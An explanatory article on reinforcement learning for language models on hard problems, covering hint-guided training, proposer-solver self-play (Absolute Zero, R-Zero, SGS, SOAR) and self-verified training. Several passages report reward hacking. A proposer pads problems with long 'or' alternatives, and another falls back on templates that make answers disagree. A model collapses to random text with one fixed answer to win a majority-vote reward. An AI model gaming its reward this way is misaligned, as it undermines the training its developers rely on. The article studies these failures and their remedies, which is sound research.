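An easier setting can still produce a problem that doesn't require the skill needed for the hard version, as happened with the two-branch graphs. Most pools of mathematics or programming problems also have no such settings, so a person or the model has to write the easier versions.

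### Starting from part of a known solution

If a hard problem already has a written solution, the model can start partway through it. In Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), Qu and colleagues add the opening of a human-written solution to the problem and instruct the model to continue from there. They test openings of several lengths and use the shortest one that leads to at least one success. If none does, they pick a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.

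Training on hard problems is split evenly between these guided versions and the original problems. POPE rewards the model for its own continuation and never trains it to copy the human text. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. HMMT is usually a harder competition than AIME.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
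| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Hard problems only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard problems with POPE and 1,000 easy ones | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

POPE increased the number of problems the model could solve, even without hints at test time. Pass@16 on the hard problems was almost ten points higher than with ordinary training. The difference in pass@1 was much larger when the training data included 1,000 easy problems, which suggests that the guided versions of hard problems keep the easy ones from interfering with learning.

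Practicing a problem with a hint can help a model solve it without one. Qu and colleagues compare this to learning the second half of a route first. Once the model can finish reliably from some midpoint, it only has to reach that midpoint on its own. Reasoning models also tend to restate and revise earlier steps, so an attempt that begins with a hint often revisits steps near the start of the problem.

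To test this explanation, the researchers told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the hint. The model then solved more problems when given hints but did worse without them, as the explanation predicts.

Other ways of encouraging exploration failed in their experiments. Rewarding the model for more random output made its writing increasingly erratic without helping it solve more problems. Training directly for pass@k made results worse, and the similar Best-of-N method had already failed on the graphs. Pass@k training and Best-of-N both need at least an occasional success to reward.

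POPE requires more outside information than any of the previous methods, because it needs written solutions rather than just an answer key. These exist for many problems, but not for unsolved research problems. Qu and colleagues also expect hints to fail when a model lacks the knowledge to understand them.

### Restarting from the model's own attempts

Exploratory Iteration, from Jiang and colleagues, needs no written solutions because it starts from the model's own partial work. During training, it stores earlier attempts in a buffer, selects one, and prompts the model to improve on it. The selection favors attempts from which the model's results varied most. Sometimes the prompt also calls for a substantially different approach. The model gets a reward only if the new answer is better than the old one, and the new answer can go into the buffer for further work.

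Each training exercise covers a single revision, but revisions accumulate because one can build on another. Jiang and colleagues tested the method on new problems, letting the model revise its answers up to 16 times, or four times for tool use. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Competition mathematics | Multi-turn tool use | Machine learning engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
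| None | 17.4% | 60.5% | 4.2% |
| GRPO | 18.7% | 73.5% | 48.0% |
| GRPO, choosing problems with varied results | 18.8% | 75.4% | 53.0% |
| Full Exploratory Iteration | 20.4% | 76.4% | 58.6% |

Choosing problems by how much their results varied gave little or no benefit in mathematics. It also made the model repeat a small number of problems, but adding the model's own attempts as new starting points restored much of the lost variety. The full method's gains over GRPO were modest in mathematics and tool use, and larger in machine learning engineering.

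In tool use, the model must complete several requests in sequence. As it mastered the early ones, the method increasingly started from later points in the conversation. This could help a model reach parts of a long task that it would seldom reach if it started from the beginning.

Problems with only a pass/fail reward are harder to make solvable this way. If every attempt fails, all get the same score and the method cannot rank them. Engineering tasks are more suitable because they have graded scores, so a program that performs badly can still be a useful starting point. Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy on new tasks but did not count how many unsolved training problems became solvable. On AIME 2025, the hardest case for their models, revision did not meaningfully improve results with any method.

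## Can a model keep the loop going by writing its own problems?

The remedies in the previous section start from existing problems or from a program that generates them, but a model can also write the problems itself. In proposer-solver training, one role, the proposer, writes problems and the other, the solver, attempts them. Training makes the solver better at answering and the proposer more likely to write problems that suit the current solver. Researchers call this asymmetric self-play because the two sides have different jobs, unlike two copies of a Go program playing each other.

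Such a loop should adjust its own difficulty. As the solver improves, old problems become too easy to earn the proposer a reward, so training pushes the proposer towards harder ones. In the toy model from earlier, m falls as the easiest remaining problems run out. A good proposer could keep m from falling by always supplying problems slightly harder than those the solver can already solve. For this to work, the loop needs correct answers to new problems, and those problems have to teach the solver something useful.

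### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

Researchers first trained proposers, models that write problems, for navigation and control tasks, and later for formal proofs. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, both from 2025, were the first well-known systems to train them for general reasoning in language models.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Python interpreter to get correct answers. One model both proposes and solves the tasks, each of which involves a program, an input and an output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. For the first two kinds of task, the proposer only has to write a program and an input, because running the program gives the output. A filter rejects programs that crash, import risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The loop started from a single example, a function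 that returns its input unchanged.

If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts at a problem, then

proposer's reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

Faro and colleagues use this score to rank problems. It is highest for problems that the solver can barely solve, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

They tested the trained models on ordinary programming and mathematics benchmarks that were not used in training. These are the average scores for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

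| Model size | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat the best comparable model trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points. On tasks like the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the two larger models kept improving.

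It's less clear that training the proposer mattered much. The full method raised the score of the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only as a solver and just prompted it to write problems, it still reached 45.4. The proposer still changed during that test, though, because it shared its weights with the solver. Showing the proposer examples of its past problems, so that it would write different ones, made a larger difference of 3 points.

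*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the solver's own answers instead of an interpreter. The proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, the solver answers each one ten times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. If a is the share of the ten answers that match it, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|a − 0.5|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 when five answers match and 0.2 when nine do. Because the reward measures agreement, a badly worded question that produces scattered answers can earn as much as a hard one.

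The proposer and solver start as copies of one model and then train separately. In each round, the proposer trains for five steps and writes 8,000 questions. The solver then trains for 15 steps on the questions where three to seven of its ten answers matched. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, along with a version where one model plays both roles. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, and the label columns give the share of majority answers that a stronger model judged correct.

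| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels, two models | Score, one shared model | Correct labels, one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6 | – | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. With two models, the next two rounds together added about one point, and the fourth lost more than that. Part of the first gain didn't depend on training the proposer, because a solver that practised on questions from an untrained proposer reached 44.4. An 8-billion-parameter model improved similarly over three rounds, from 49.2 to 53.4, 53.8 and 54.7. Huang and colleagues found that larger models also decline, but start to do so later.

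Wrong labels are the obvious possible cause of the decline, and the next section covers them. Huang and colleagues doubt that they are the whole explanation. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were. This is weak evidence, since a small model may tolerate fewer errors. But Huang and colleagues also suggest that training only on self-written material makes that material less varied, and later work supports this.

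### How the proposer's questions narrow

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, ran R-Zero for five rounds and tracked the proposer's output. Most of the loss in difficulty came between the first and second rounds, when the solver's average score on new questions jumped from 50% to 86% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 71% to 92% for an 8-billion-parameter one. R-Zero keeps only questions on which the solver scores between 30% and 70%, so most of the new ones were too easy to use. By the end, only 6.4% of the larger model's questions were in that range.

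Huang and colleagues had reported that the questions became harder, but they looked only at questions that passed the filter. One fixed solver's accuracy on those questions fell from 59% to 47% between the first and third rounds. Both findings can be true if the proposer writes fewer and fewer usable questions, and those few are difficult.

A developer could easily miss the narrowing because measures of repeated wording hardly changed, even though the questions covered a limited range of underlying types. Dineen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a difference between language and games. A player can create a difficult position in Go only by finding one that demands good play, whereas a proposer can earn its reward with a few question templates that reliably make the solver's answers disagree, even if it hasn't learned what makes a question hard.

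One remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's tokens and redraws the selection for every batch. Tokens needed for formatting stay available. The proposer can work around any particular blocked word, but it can't settle on one fixed wording because those words may be blocked in the next batch.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero, 5 rounds | With 15% blocked | With 25% blocked |
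|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

Without token blocking, five rounds of self-play improved the larger model by only half a point. Blocking 25% of tokens added another 4.4 points, though 3.7 of those came from three small competition sets on which scores vary a lot between runs. It also increased the number of the proposer's questions in the right range from 510 to 1,408, and the number of those with correct answers from 163 to 325.

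To test the questions separately from the rest of the loop, Dineen and colleagues trained a new 4-billion-parameter model on only the final-round questions whose answers an outside model confirmed. It scored 41.3 when trained on the more varied questions and 38.2 when trained on the ordinary ones, so the variety itself seems to help, even when all the answers are right.

Vocabulary dropout doesn't always help. The stronger setting made the smaller model worse, and dropout lowered the solver's score by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-parameter proposer wrote questions for a 4-billion-parameter solver. Even without dropout, the solver scored only half a point higher with that proposer than with one its own size, so a more capable proposer doesn't automatically write more useful questions.

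### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, gave the loop a fixed goal and a reliable verifier. The goal was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 statements in Lean, mostly translations of problems from school to undergraduate level. They had removed statements that were easy for two earlier provers or appeared to be false. They ran more than 200 rounds, compared with R-Zero's four.

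The method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), has a proposer (called the conjecturer), a solver and a guide, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. For each target statement the solver has not yet proved, the conjecturer writes one related but simpler practice statement. The solver attempts every target and practice statement eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs, except those for problems it solved in more than half of its attempts. The guide scores how useful and clean each practice statement is.

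The guide gives three ratings. Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the statement contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. The score is

guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero, and the score can't go below zero. If the solver's success rate on the practice statement is s, then

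proposer's reward = (1 − s) × guide score

The first factor becomes zero if the solver never succeeds, or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Suppose the solver proves a statement in two of eight attempts, and the guide rates it 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity, with no redundancy. The reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. If the conclusion were a tangle of unrelated alternatives with a complexity of 3, the reward would be zero, however well its difficulty suited the solver. (SGS then rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1.)

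For comparison, Bailey and colleagues trained the solver on the targets alone with three forms of reinforcement learning, and used the best of them as the baseline. They fitted a curve to the share of targets that each method had solved so far:

share solved after C attempts = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the limit the curve approaches. C_mid is the number of attempts at which the curve is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how sharply it rises. SGS passed the baseline's fitted limit in fewer than 80 rounds, and its fitted limit was 7% higher.

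After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover solves with four attempts at each. This is impressive for the smaller model, but the comparison favors it. It made about 1,600 attempts at each target, eight per round, and was also training on these problems. The result is therefore weak evidence of which model would do better on new problems.

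SGS solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never solved. This figure overstates SGS's advantage, partly because SGS had made 8 million attempts by then and the baseline only 4 million, counting attempts at practice statements. The baseline also scores zero on this group by definition, though a second run of it might well have solved a few of these targets. The total number of targets solved is a fairer comparison, and SGS was consistently ahead on it.

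Another observation fits the idea of stepping stones. When Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 targets that SGS solved, they found that the accompanying practice statements were suitable for training more often as the solver got closer to proving the target. The practice may have led to the proof, but the same pattern would appear if the solver was getting better at that kind of problem for other reasons.

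### Removing one part at a time

Bailey and colleagues also ran versions of SGS with parts missing or changed, and these are more informative than the headline results.

| Version | Practice problems | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Steady supply, similar in style to the targets | Most, with a fitted limit of 67.1% |
| No guide | Many more that the solver could prove | Fewer, with a fitted limit of 65.5% |
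| Frozen proposer, no guide | Supply shrank as the solver learned them | Fewer still, but more than the baseline |
| Proposer never shown the targets, no guide | Plenty at a suitable difficulty | No more than the baseline |
| Full SGS with a different training method for the solver | Nearly all always solved or never solved | About the same as that method with no proposer |

Without the guide, the proposer earned rewards for problems that didn't help the solver. Eventually, more than 80% of its statements ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Proving any one alternative proves the whole statement, so a long list can make a problem more confusing without requiring a new technique. For one target about the sides of a triangle, the version with the guide wrote a practice problem that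 assumed an order for the side lengths, which is one of the cases the proof needs, while the version without it wrote a convoluted list of alternatives.

The fitted limits differ by only 1.6 points. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main curve to random halves of its data, the limit had a standard deviation of 1.1%. If both limits are that uncertain, the uncertainty in their difference is about as large as the difference. The better evidence is that the full version had solved more targets at every point in training.

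The frozen proposer failed for a different reason. Its problems were sensible but always came from the same range, and the solver soon mastered them. The solver then had nothing new to practice on, so the method became ordinary reinforcement learning on the target problems. AlphaProof also used a fixed model to write variants, but it generated far more of them.

In the version where the proposer never saw the targets, it could still write plenty of problems at the right difficulty, but practising on them didn't help the solver with the targets. The right difficulty alone therefore doesn't make a problem useful, even with a perfect verifier and a large supply of problems.

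The last version used CISPO, a method that compares attempts in groups, as GRPO does. The solver's attempts became nearly identical, so it either solved a problem every time or never did. Neither outcome earns the proposer anything, so the proposer had no signal to learn from. A loss of variety in one role can thus stop the other from learning. Bailey and colleagues think that group comparison could still work with an added measure to preserve variety. (The wider debate about this loss of variety, or entropy collapse, comes in a later section.)

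These results show that the number of solvable problems is a poor measure of progress in this kind of loop. Two versions gave the solver more to practise on than full SGS did, but both solved fewer targets. A developer who tracked only how many problems were solved each round, including self-written ones, would have preferred a version that solved fewer targets. It is safer to count successes on a fixed set of problems that the proposer can't change.

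SGS also depends on some outside help. The guide judges problems using a rating scale that Bailey and colleagues designed during a long trial run, by reading the generated problems and adding a rule for each flaw they noticed. They also trained the guide on 2,048 examples written with GPT-4.1 mini, because the prover had become poor at following instructions.

### Rewarding a teacher for its student's progress

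A more direct approach is to measure whether a practice problem helps. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, using a method called SOAR. They collected mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary training on these problems soon levelled off.

SOAR starts with two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher writes questions and answers without seeing the hard problems. The student trains for a few steps on a small set of these questions and answers, then attempts a sample of the hard problems. The teacher's reward is the improvement in the student's score. When the teacher's average reward stays high enough, the improved student becomes the new starting point, and the teacher has to write questions that help this better student.

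Sundaram and colleagues then trained new students on the hard problems together with the questions that had produced these improvements. Compared with students trained on the hard problems alone, these students scored 9.3 points higher in pass@32 on problems from MATH (about double the score) and 4.2 points higher on problems from HARP, another mathematics collection (about one and a half times the score). Training on the hard problems alone with more attempts per problem did not close the gap. However, adding the full human-written MATH training set worked better than adding the teacher's questions.

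A model can fail a problem 128 times in a row and still be able to solve it occasionally. If its pass rate on the problem is 0.25%, it has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts and an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 new ones. The original model's pass@32 on the selected MATH problems was also about 8%. SOAR therefore made very rare successes more common, but it's less certain that it made any impossible problem solvable.

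The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems, so writing useful practice questions and solving difficult ones seem to be partly separate skills. This is encouraging for self-written curricula, because a teacher may be able to help with problems it can't solve itself. Similarly, a person who can't solve a hard calculus problem may still be able to write exercises on the chain rule.

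For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained other teachers with the usual reward for questions that the student answers correctly about half the time.

| Teacher's reward | Questions with correct answers | Variety of questions | Effect on students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's measured progress | 33% | Similar to the original model | Larger and more consistent gains |
| Intermediate difficulty | 55% | About 70% lower | Smaller gains, sometimes a collapse |

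About 63% of the questions in the first group were well-posed, meaning they made mathematical sense and had a definite answer, but only a third came with the right answer. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that when a model is stuck, a question's structure matters more than the correctness of its answer. The comparison only partly supports this, because the two groups also differed in variety. It shows that correct answers can't make up for repetitive questions, but not how much correct answers to the more varied questions would have helped the students.

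SOAR's main disadvantage is that it uses extra compute on a short training run to evaluate each set of questions, while SGS gets its reward from attempts that the solver makes anyway. SOAR also needs real problems with known answers to measure progress, so it still depends on a human-written test even though it replaces human-written practice material.

### Does each round contain anything new to learn?

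Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer a general explanation for these failures. They argue that a self-play loop keeps improving only if the amount of learnable information in its data grows from round to round. Their definition considers all the models that a learner with limited size and computing could become, and selects the one that minimises

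length of the model's description + average length of the data when the model encodes it

The first term is the learnable information, also called epiplexity, and the second is what still looks random to the learner. A thousand copies of one trivial problem have little of either, while a list of coin flips has a lot of randomness and nothing to learn. Useful training data has patterns that the learner doesn't know yet but can discover. The amount of learnable information depends on the learner, since a pattern that a large model can find may look like noise to a small one.

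To estimate how much learnable information a dataset contains for a given model, Liu and colleagues train the model on the data and add up how much better it predicts each token at the end of training than when it first saw that token. If encoding a million tokens takes an average of 2 bits per token when the model first sees them and 1.5 bits after training, the estimate is about 500,000 bits.

This definition also helps answer the common objection that a model can't learn anything new from its own output. Rearranging what a model already contains creates no new information in the strict sense of information theory, but a model has limited computing power, and some things are easy to produce and hard to work backwards from. For example, running a program takes a moment, while finding an input that gives a particular output may take a long search. A proposer can therefore write problems that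 a solver can still learn from, even though both started with the same knowledge.

Liu and colleagues propose three conditions for lasting improvement. The solver's gains must carry over to the proposer and verifier, so that they keep up with it. The model's size or its computing budget per problem must grow. And the system must look for outside information that suits its current level, for example by searching for documents on topics where the solver keeps failing.

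In small experiments with Absolute Zero's tasks, stronger proposers generally wrote problems with more learnable information, and writing a program from examples offered more of it than the other two tasks. Over several rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became repetitive. Dineen and colleagues used the same measure on R-Zero and found about 35% more learnable information with vocabulary dropout, which also produced better solvers in most of their tests.

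The evidence better supports the general idea that a solver needs something new to learn in every round than the strict claim that each round must offer more than the last. A constant amount could produce steady improvement. Liu and colleagues also did not demonstrate continued improvement in a system that meets their three conditions. Outside information is evidently not enough by itself. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver that both rely on an external search system, and Liu and colleagues list it among the systems that peaked early and then declined.

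The measure also can't distinguish useful patterns from useless ones, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The long lists of alternatives in the unguided version of SGS might have given a solver plenty to learn, but little that was useful for the target problems. Researchers would still need a fixed set of problems to tell which patterns are useful.

### Is self-play unbounded in principle?

Bailey and colleagues write that nothing in principle limits what self-play can learn, and Zhao and colleagues say that their loop can repeat indefinitely. A good argument for this is that Python and Lean allow an unlimited number of problems at every level of difficulty, and their checks are as reliable for hard problems as for easy ones. Self-play also took AlphaZero to superhuman strength at Go without training on any human games.

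But an unlimited supply of problems doesn't guarantee unlimited learning. In Go, a program that learns to beat stronger opponents is getting better at what its developers want. A proposer's reward depends on a substitute for how useful a problem is, such as a pass rate near one half. Endless problems have the right pass rate but teach nothing of value, and longer training gives the proposer more chances to find them. A model of fixed size can also hold only a limited amount of skill.

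The plateaus don't prove a general limit either. R-Zero declined as more of its labels became wrong, so its result is weak evidence about loops with a reliable verifier. SGS had such a verifier and was still solving new targets late in its run. Its fitted limit of 67.1% depends partly on the choice of curve, since a curve of that form always levels off. Some of the remaining targets may also be unprovable because of translation errors that the filters missed.

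All of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. In Absolute Zero, larger models gained more, and Bailey and colleagues expect larger proposers to write better problems, though they tested only one size. In R-Zero, pairing a large proposer with a small solver gave weak results, which suggests that size will help less if the reward remains a poor measure of how useful a problem is.

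Bailey and colleagues also expect that a frozen guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of practice that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide to recognise practice statements that were soon followed by a proof of the target. This would bring SGS closer to SOAR, which rewards measured progress, but SGS would use records the loop already produces instead of a separate training run for each set of questions.

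## What happens when the loop trains on wrong answers?

Self-training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, training makes the model more likely to give that answer again, so it appears more often in the next round and has more chances to be accepted. Mistakes can spread in the same way as useful techniques, as they did in the error avalanches in arithmetic.

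The harm from training on wrong answers depends largely on whether the verifier is independent of the model. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof however often the model writes it, while a vote among the model's own answers is more likely to select a mistake as the mistake becomes more common.

### How a wrong answer wins the vote

In the first worked example, a model made eight attempts at a sum whose answer is 63. Two attempts were correct, but three gave 45. A self-consistency reward gives 1 to attempts with the most common answer, here 45, and 0 to the rest. Group comparison then gives each 45 an advantage of +1.29 and each 63 an advantage of −0.77, so training makes the correct answer less likely.

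Suppose each round doubles the odds of the winning answer (an arbitrary choice) and the other answers keep their relative proportions.

| Round | Share answering 45 | Share answering 63 | Chance that at least 5 of 8 attempts answer 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 14% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 18.2% | 47% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 11.8% | 82% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 6.9% | 97% |

A filter that required five matching answers would usually reject the answer 45 at the start, but by round 3 it would almost always accept it.

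If 63 had started as the most common answer, the same process would have reinforced it instead. Voting therefore helps on problems where the correct answer is already the most common one. If a model has an average pass rate of 40% but the correct answer is the most common one on 60% of the problems, its accuracy could rise to 60% without any outside information. Accuracy would then level off if training on one problem had no effect on the others, but real loops sometimes do much worse.

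### How well can a model judge its own answers?

A model can also act as its own verifier by labelling each answer correct or incorrect, or by giving it a mark out of ten. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how useful these judgements are with the generation-verification gap. For a verifier that accepts or rejects answers,

generation-verification gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers

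(The general definition also covers verifiers that give scores, which then determine how much weight each answer gets.)

In one example, a model is asked how much someone who earns $12 an hour makes for 50 minutes of babysitting. Three of its five answers give the correct $10, so its accuracy is 60%. The filter accepts two of the correct answers and one wrong one, so 66.7% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 6.7 points over the model's own accuracy. A new model that matched the accepted answers would score 66.7%. If the gap is zero, the accepted answers are no more accurate than the model's ordinary output, so training on them offers no improvement, and if the gap is negative, they are worse.

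Song and colleagues measured the gap on grade-school and competition mathematics. For the smallest models, it was zero or negative with nearly every judging method. The gap was 24.9 points when a 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model judged answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter one, 2.4 points when the large model judged its own answers, and −4.1 points when the small model judged the large one's. A better solver makes mistakes that are harder to detect, so a verifier that doesn't improve becomes less useful as the loop continues.

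When Song and colleagues ran the loop repeatedly on grade-school problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the first round's improvement in accuracy came from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learning to put answers in the required format, rather than from judgement.

### The solver-verifier model

Sun et al. turn this idea into equations. They measure ability by uncertainty, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to its own answer. U_s is the solver's uncertainty, measured on single answers. U_v is the verifier's, measured on the best of several answers after the model has discarded those it rated poorly. The difference between them, G = U_s − U_v, drives improvement:

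dU_s/dt = −αE, dU_v/dt = −βE, with E ≈ kG − b

Here t is training time in epochs, α and β set how quickly the solver and the verifier improve, and k and b are constants. Sun et al. assume that the solver improves faster, so α is larger than β. If G₀ is the starting gap, then

G(t) = (G₀ − b/k) e^(−k(α − β)t) + b/k

and the solver's uncertainty approaches the limit

U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − α(G₀ − b/k) / (α − β)

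For example, suppose α = 0.4, β = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 0, and the solver starts at 100 and the verifier at 70. The gap of 30 halves about every 2.3 epochs, and both end up at 60. With a better verifier that starts at 60, both end up at about 47. If the verifier never improves (β = 0), the solver ends up at 70. The limit depends on how good the verifier is at the start and how much it improves along with the solver.

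Exponential curves closely fitted the uncertainty of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, over ten epochs. Its accuracy on the MATH problems used for training rose from 30% to 45%. Adding answers from the stronger DeepSeek-V3 raised final accuracy on MATH by another 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for a small Llama model, but gave no clear gain on grade-school problems. Whether those answers came early or late in training made little difference.

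The main weakness of this theory is that it treats greater certainty as improvement. A model that becomes steadily more certain that the answer is 45 would count as improving even if 45 is wrong. Accuracy did rise in the experiments, but the equations describe only certainty, so they can't predict when accuracy will fall.

### Is there a minimum accuracy for self-judged training?

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested self-judged training on logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie. A Gemma 3 model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one repeatedly, then trained to prefer those it had judged correct. In another version, it revised rejected solutions and learned from the revisions it accepted. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model using the true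 answers.

| Model size | Start | Own judgements | Own judgements, with revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The figures for training on the model's own judgements come from the best of four strictness settings. The smallest model got worse with the other three. Qi and colleagues infer that a model needs to start at about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its judgements do more good than harm.

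That threshold is only a rough guess, since the results don't show what happens between 8% and 31%. Even with the true answers, the smallest model improved by less than five points, so bad judgement wasn't its only problem.

The figure probably doesn't carry over to other tasks either. In Song and colleagues' tests, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles, but filtering its solutions with its own judgements raised accuracy by 17 points. On trivia questions, the same model started at 41% and the gain was close to zero, since a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it. The gain depends on how well the model can judge answers on that particular task, and its accuracy in producing them is a poor guide to this.

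More rounds of self-judgement helped the 4-billion-parameter model, but by less each time, as it reached 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1%. When Qi and colleagues switched to the true answers in the second round, it reached 53.2%. The model could evidently still learn much from these puzzles, so the slowdown came largely from its own judgements.

### Collapse under a reward for agreement

The clearest example of early success followed by collapse is in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model without an answer key. The model attempted each problem 32 times, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the most common one. They tested the model on separate competition problems.

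At first, this worked about as well as training on the true answers. With training problems from MATH or past AIME competitions, the peak score was about the same as with true answers. On the harder problems released with *DAPO*, the score rose at a similar rate, peaked at about twice the original model's score after about 400 to 600 steps, and then fell sharply, while training on true answers kept improving the model. Longer training on MATH led to a similar collapse.

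At the point of collapse, the reward suddenly rose towards its maximum and the model's output moved far from the original model's. The model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This strategy maximizes the reward because the model's answers to each problem always match. The model had learned a shortcut that worked on every problem, which is different from a wrong answer winning the vote on one.

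Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, again without answers. Its attempts at each problem converged on one answer, but accuracy did not collapse. They suggest that with so few problems, the model's attempts at each one soon all give the same answer, which leaves no further training signal, whereas a large set keeps pushing the model towards a shortcut. Ding's mathematical model supports this explanation, because it also ties collapse to training on many questions.

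Three remedies helped:

- **Stopping early.** Scores on different tests peaked at about the same time, so a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of the *DAPO* set, was enough to find a good stopping point.
- **Fixing the labels.** The original model voted on every problem once, before training, and those answers never changed.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of the *DAPO* problems stayed stable for three passes through the data and came close to the results of training on the full set with true answers. Choosing the easy problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself also worked, and this doesn't require an answer key.

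Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels performed about as well as updated labels and were more stable. Updating the labels could in principle compound gains across rounds, because a better model should vote for better answers. In their results, however, this feedback between model and labels brought little benefit and made collapse possible.

### How much error can training tolerate on fixed problems?

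In *Rate or Fate?*, whether training survives a faulty verifier depends on J, the measure of reliability mentioned earlier:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. According to the theory, training with it reaches the same final accuracy as training with a perfect verifier but takes about twice as many steps. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems, artificial errors slowed learning when J was positive and made the model worse when J was negative.

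In the voting example, the vote rejects both correct answers and accepts three of the six wrong ones, so J is −0.5 on that problem. A vote can have a high average J over a set of problems but a negative J on the problems that are hardest for the model.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured how much random error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. Each time a problem came up, they randomly decided, with a fixed probability, whether to swap passes and failures in every test result for all of the model's attempts at it. They used the real test results for evaluation.

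With correct rewards, the score was 0.890, which is roughly the share of tests passed. With up to 20% of the groups reversed, the average score stayed within one point of this, and at 30% it was two points lower. It dropped substantially at 40%. These figures are imprecise because there were only 90 evaluation problems. At 20%, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

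Reversing all the rewards in a group also reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its correct value. At 20% error, the signal is still 60% of its original strength and points in the right direction. At 50%, the errors cancel it out completely. (The model still received an accurate penalty for badly formatted answers, so some of what it learned at high error rates may have been formatting.)

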